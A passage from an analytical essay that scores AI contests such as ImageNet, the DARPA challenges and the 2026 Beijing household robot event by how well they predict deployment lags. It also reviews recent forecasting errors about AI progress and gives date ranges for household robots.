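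| Netflix Prize, for recommending films | Yes | No, over a million ratings | No | Yes | No | 2 |
| Robotics Challenge, for disaster work | Yes | Yes, two runs | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 |

In the two cases with no points, the capability reached users within eight months. The three robot and driving cases have four or five points, and none produced even checked use within a decade. Interactive tests go with longer lags, even though they are more realistic than static ones, because organisers use them for interactive jobs, which are harder to do reliably. A static test of driving, using photographs of junctions, would have been an even worse guide to driverless taxis.

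Coding agents are an exception. They have as many points as the Urban Challenge, but developers were using them widely before the best scores approached 100%, because a developer can check a change before it takes effect. The points therefore predict unsupervised use better than use with human checking, which also depends on how quickly someone can inspect the work.

The five questions fail in a different way for the Netflix Prize. Errors did little harm and data were plentiful, but the winning system never went into service. None of the questions covers whether the last improvement is worth the effort of deploying it. A record score can require a system too complicated to run, while a simpler entry from two years earlier provides most of the benefit.

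ImageNet is closer to a controlled comparison, because one breakthrough in method led to products for several jobs. Facebook was describing photographs to blind users three and a half years after AlexNet's win. In 2018, about five and a half years after the win, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which checks for one eye disease without a doctor. After almost ten years, European regulators cleared ChestLink to report some chest X-rays on its own. For reading medical scans, ImageNet would get three points, because it left out conditions such as differences between hospital scanners, covered a small part of the job and gave no weight to the harm an error could do. The wait was longer where the job was broader and mistakes were more dangerous, though medical regulation accounts for part of the difference.

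### Why seven cases are weak evidence

These seven contests are in the table because people remember them. Escalante and Kruchinina list the competition tracks of the main conferences in machine learning and related fields. As of 2022, the latest editions of about two dozen conferences and contest series included roughly 200 tasks, 38 of them at one medical-imaging conference. Most of those contests will never appear in a history of technology, either because nothing came of them or because a useful product arrived with little publicity. Nobody knows how well the five questions would work on the other 200.

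The scores also come from someone who already knew the outcomes. In 2026, it is easy to see that the Urban Challenge left out conditions a taxi could not avoid. The racing teams published lists of those omissions at the time, which reduces the concern about hindsight, but counting them as one point, the same as having too few trials, is arbitrary. A fairer test would have people score new contests from the rulebooks alone, publish the scores, and later compare them with actual deployment dates.

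Even perfect scores could not show which feature matters most, because RoboCup and the Robotics Challenge have identical answers, as do ImageNet and AlphaFold. The features tend to occur together, since a physical robot is expensive to test many times and also likely to hurt someone if it fails.

Averaging the lags would also be misleading, because the average could include only technologies that have reached real use. It would leave out household and disaster robots, which have no final lag yet and are among the slowest cases.

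The arrival dates are open to dispute. In *Rethinking “driverless cars”*, Marcus argues that a car whose software often calls a remote centre for help is only semi-autonomous, with its assistant outside the car. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026) dates the mass-scale deployment of driverless taxis to 2025, when Waymo was providing about 450,000 trips a week, but notes that people off-site can take over when necessary. By Marcus's standard, the lag to unsupervised use is 19 years and still growing. The table uses 13 years because Waymo's remote staff generally advise the cars and don't drive them.

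### When forecasters expected too little

In the driving and household cases, people expected AI too soon, but over the past two years they have mostly expected it too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, were the furthest behind, along with the general public. AI researchers did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd found that what they predicted would happen in six months usually took between six and 18.

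| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
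| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most forecasters about both benchmarks, so the typical error was larger than his. Mathematics surprised people the most. In December 2024, a survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, and the median estimate was about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. It also seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years.

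Todd gives two main reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he was unsure whether that would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also read small gains on a benchmark as small progress. A score that rises from 2% to 4% has doubled. If it keeps doubling, it reaches 64% after four more steps, whereas someone who expects two more points each time predicts 12%.

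But Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have a large effect on economic growth or employment. By August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of the 12 prominent public predictions it tracks. Only one had come true, and it was about a contest result: AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Three of the four failed predictions were about AI's effect on work: radiologists becoming obsolete, AI writing 90% of code by 2025, and agents joining the workforce that year. Five predictions are far too few to estimate a success rate, and the most prominent predictions are probably more extreme than most. The verdict on agents is also debatable, given how many GitHub projects they had reached by October 2025.

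Brooks, in *AGI Has Been Delayed*, collected Elon Musk's predictions for self-driving Teslas, whose dates kept moving back. In 2015 Musk expected complete autonomy by 2017. In 2017 he said people would be able to sleep in their cars in about two years. In 2019 he predicted that a million Teslas needing no attention from the driver would be on the road the next year. Brooks correctly predicted that no Tesla taxis would be carrying paying passengers without a safety driver on the last day of 2020. But he also doubted that autonomous cars would be on the roads within a few years, and Waymo opened its driverless service to the public 17 months after he wrote that.

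The two kinds of error are compatible, because a deployment forecast has two parts:

date of use = date of the test result + lag

People forecasting driverless cars after 2007 already knew the test result, so their error was entirely in estimating the time from the test to deployment. They underestimated how much work remained on pedestrians, bad weather and rare failures. The forecasters in Todd's review were mostly predicting test results. A model's benchmark score doesn't depend on conditions the benchmark leaves out, and developers can train on similar tasks and try again within weeks.

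Revenue also grew quickly because customers pay for agents whose work they still have to correct. A driverless taxi company, by contrast, earns little until it can remove the driver.

Errors in the two parts of a forecast can cancel out. Suppose a forecaster expects AI to pass a bookkeeping test in 2030 and companies to let it keep their books unsupervised a year later. If AI passes in 2026 but companies wait five years, the forecast of 2031 is right, although both parts were wrong by four years. If the forecaster sees the early test result and changes the forecast to 2027, still assuming a one-year wait, the new forecast will be four years too early.

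### Reading the 2026 household robot contest

In August 2026, the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing included a household event for the first time. *Robots make beds, shelve books as China's robot games leave stadium* (Tao, 2026) reports that 38 teams entered. Robots had to tidy a living room for up to 75 points, fold clothes for 100, and wash and hang laundry for 125. Partway through, a voice told the robot to stop, bring in a parcel and carry on. Teams could steer their robots remotely, but that halved their score.

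A robot from the Chinese company Galbot won without human control. 北青网's *全自主参赛拿下三项金牌* (2026), which reads like company publicity, gives its score as 305 and describes this as close to full marks. Tao lists only 300 points, so the scoring must have included something else, and the score can't be converted to a percentage. The runner-up, from Harbin Engineering University and a company partner, also completed every task autonomously, according to 赵's *世界人形机器人运动会上 “启元H1”家政赛道获佳绩* (2026), so the evidence is stronger than if it came from one developer's robot.

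A forecaster who used the five questions to predict when people will be able to buy a home robot that tidies and does laundry would get mixed answers.

The contest left out conditions that owners can't avoid. The course closely copied a real home, but teams could prepare for known chores, and the Harbin team spent more than three months doing so. The parcel was a good addition, but Tao's article described it on the event's first day, so after that its timing was more of a surprise than the task itself. Objects in every home also differ from those on the course in material, softness and angle. A member of the organising committee told 北京日报's *“硅基帮手”迈出走向生活的第一步* (2026) that the autonomous robots had exceeded many people's expectations but could still go wrong after slight changes in any of these.

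There were also far too few trials to show that the robot was reliable. Galbot's robot completed its run and then passed a check that required it to repeat its skills. Even if the check counts as a second full run, two successes in two attempts are compatible with a failure rate as high as 78%, by the same 95% rule used for the 2007 cars. Rivière and Denain think that robots able to fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability could open up a large consumer market at around $20,000. Showing 90% reliability by that rule would take 29 successful runs in a row.

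北青网 reports that most teams in the practical events chose remote control despite the penalty. If they were trying to maximise their scores, they expected their robots to earn less than half as many points alone as with a person steering, so the winner was well ahead of the typical robot.

Doing laundry is interactive, since a dropped shirt or a jammed door changes what the robot has to do next. The contest covered a fair share of the job, a larger share than a pancake demonstration covered of cooking. But The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) notes that no robot can yet reliably handle the whole laundry process, which includes sorting clothes for different programmes and ironing them.

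Most laundry errors do little harm and are easy to see. A badly folded shirt matters much less than a self-driving car failing to detect a cyclist. The serious risks come from the robot itself, which could fall on a child or flood a bathroom while its owner is out. A maker can reduce those risks by making the robot light, putting it on a wheeled base, and having it stop when someone comes near.

The total is three clear points, for omitted conditions, too few trials and interactivity, plus partial points for the share of the job and the harm an error could do. That is better than the RoboCup pancakes but much worse than photo search. Each range below is a judgement meant to have about an 80% chance of including the true date.

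| Kind of use | What would count | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Checked use | Robots on sale do these chores in customers' homes while a remote operator watches | Late 2026 to 2028 |
| First unsupervised use | Customers leave a robot to do both chores with nobody watching | 2028 to 2035 |
| Wide use | Robots do both chores every week in a million homes | 2031 to 2042 |

Checked use could begin almost immediately, because NEO is already on sale with human operators. The range for unsupervised use starts early because household robots are improving quickly and their mistakes are usually less serious than a car's. Full success at the BEHAVIOR Challenge, for example, rose fourfold. The range extends to 2035 because reliability in unfamiliar homes is still largely untested, and driving, an interactive job with similarly few trials behind it, took 13 years.

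Wide use of household robots requires factories, repair services and a price that a million households will pay. Waymo took about four and a half years to get through that stage. Household robots could get through it faster because they don't need a map of each new city, or more slowly because families need them less than cities need taxis.

A different contest could narrow these ranges considerably. If the organisers sent robots into 29 ordinary homes that no team had seen, and one robot finished the chores in all of them without help, unsupervised use would probably be two or three years away. If the robots failed in most of the homes, 2028 would look much too early, however well they had done on the Beijing course.
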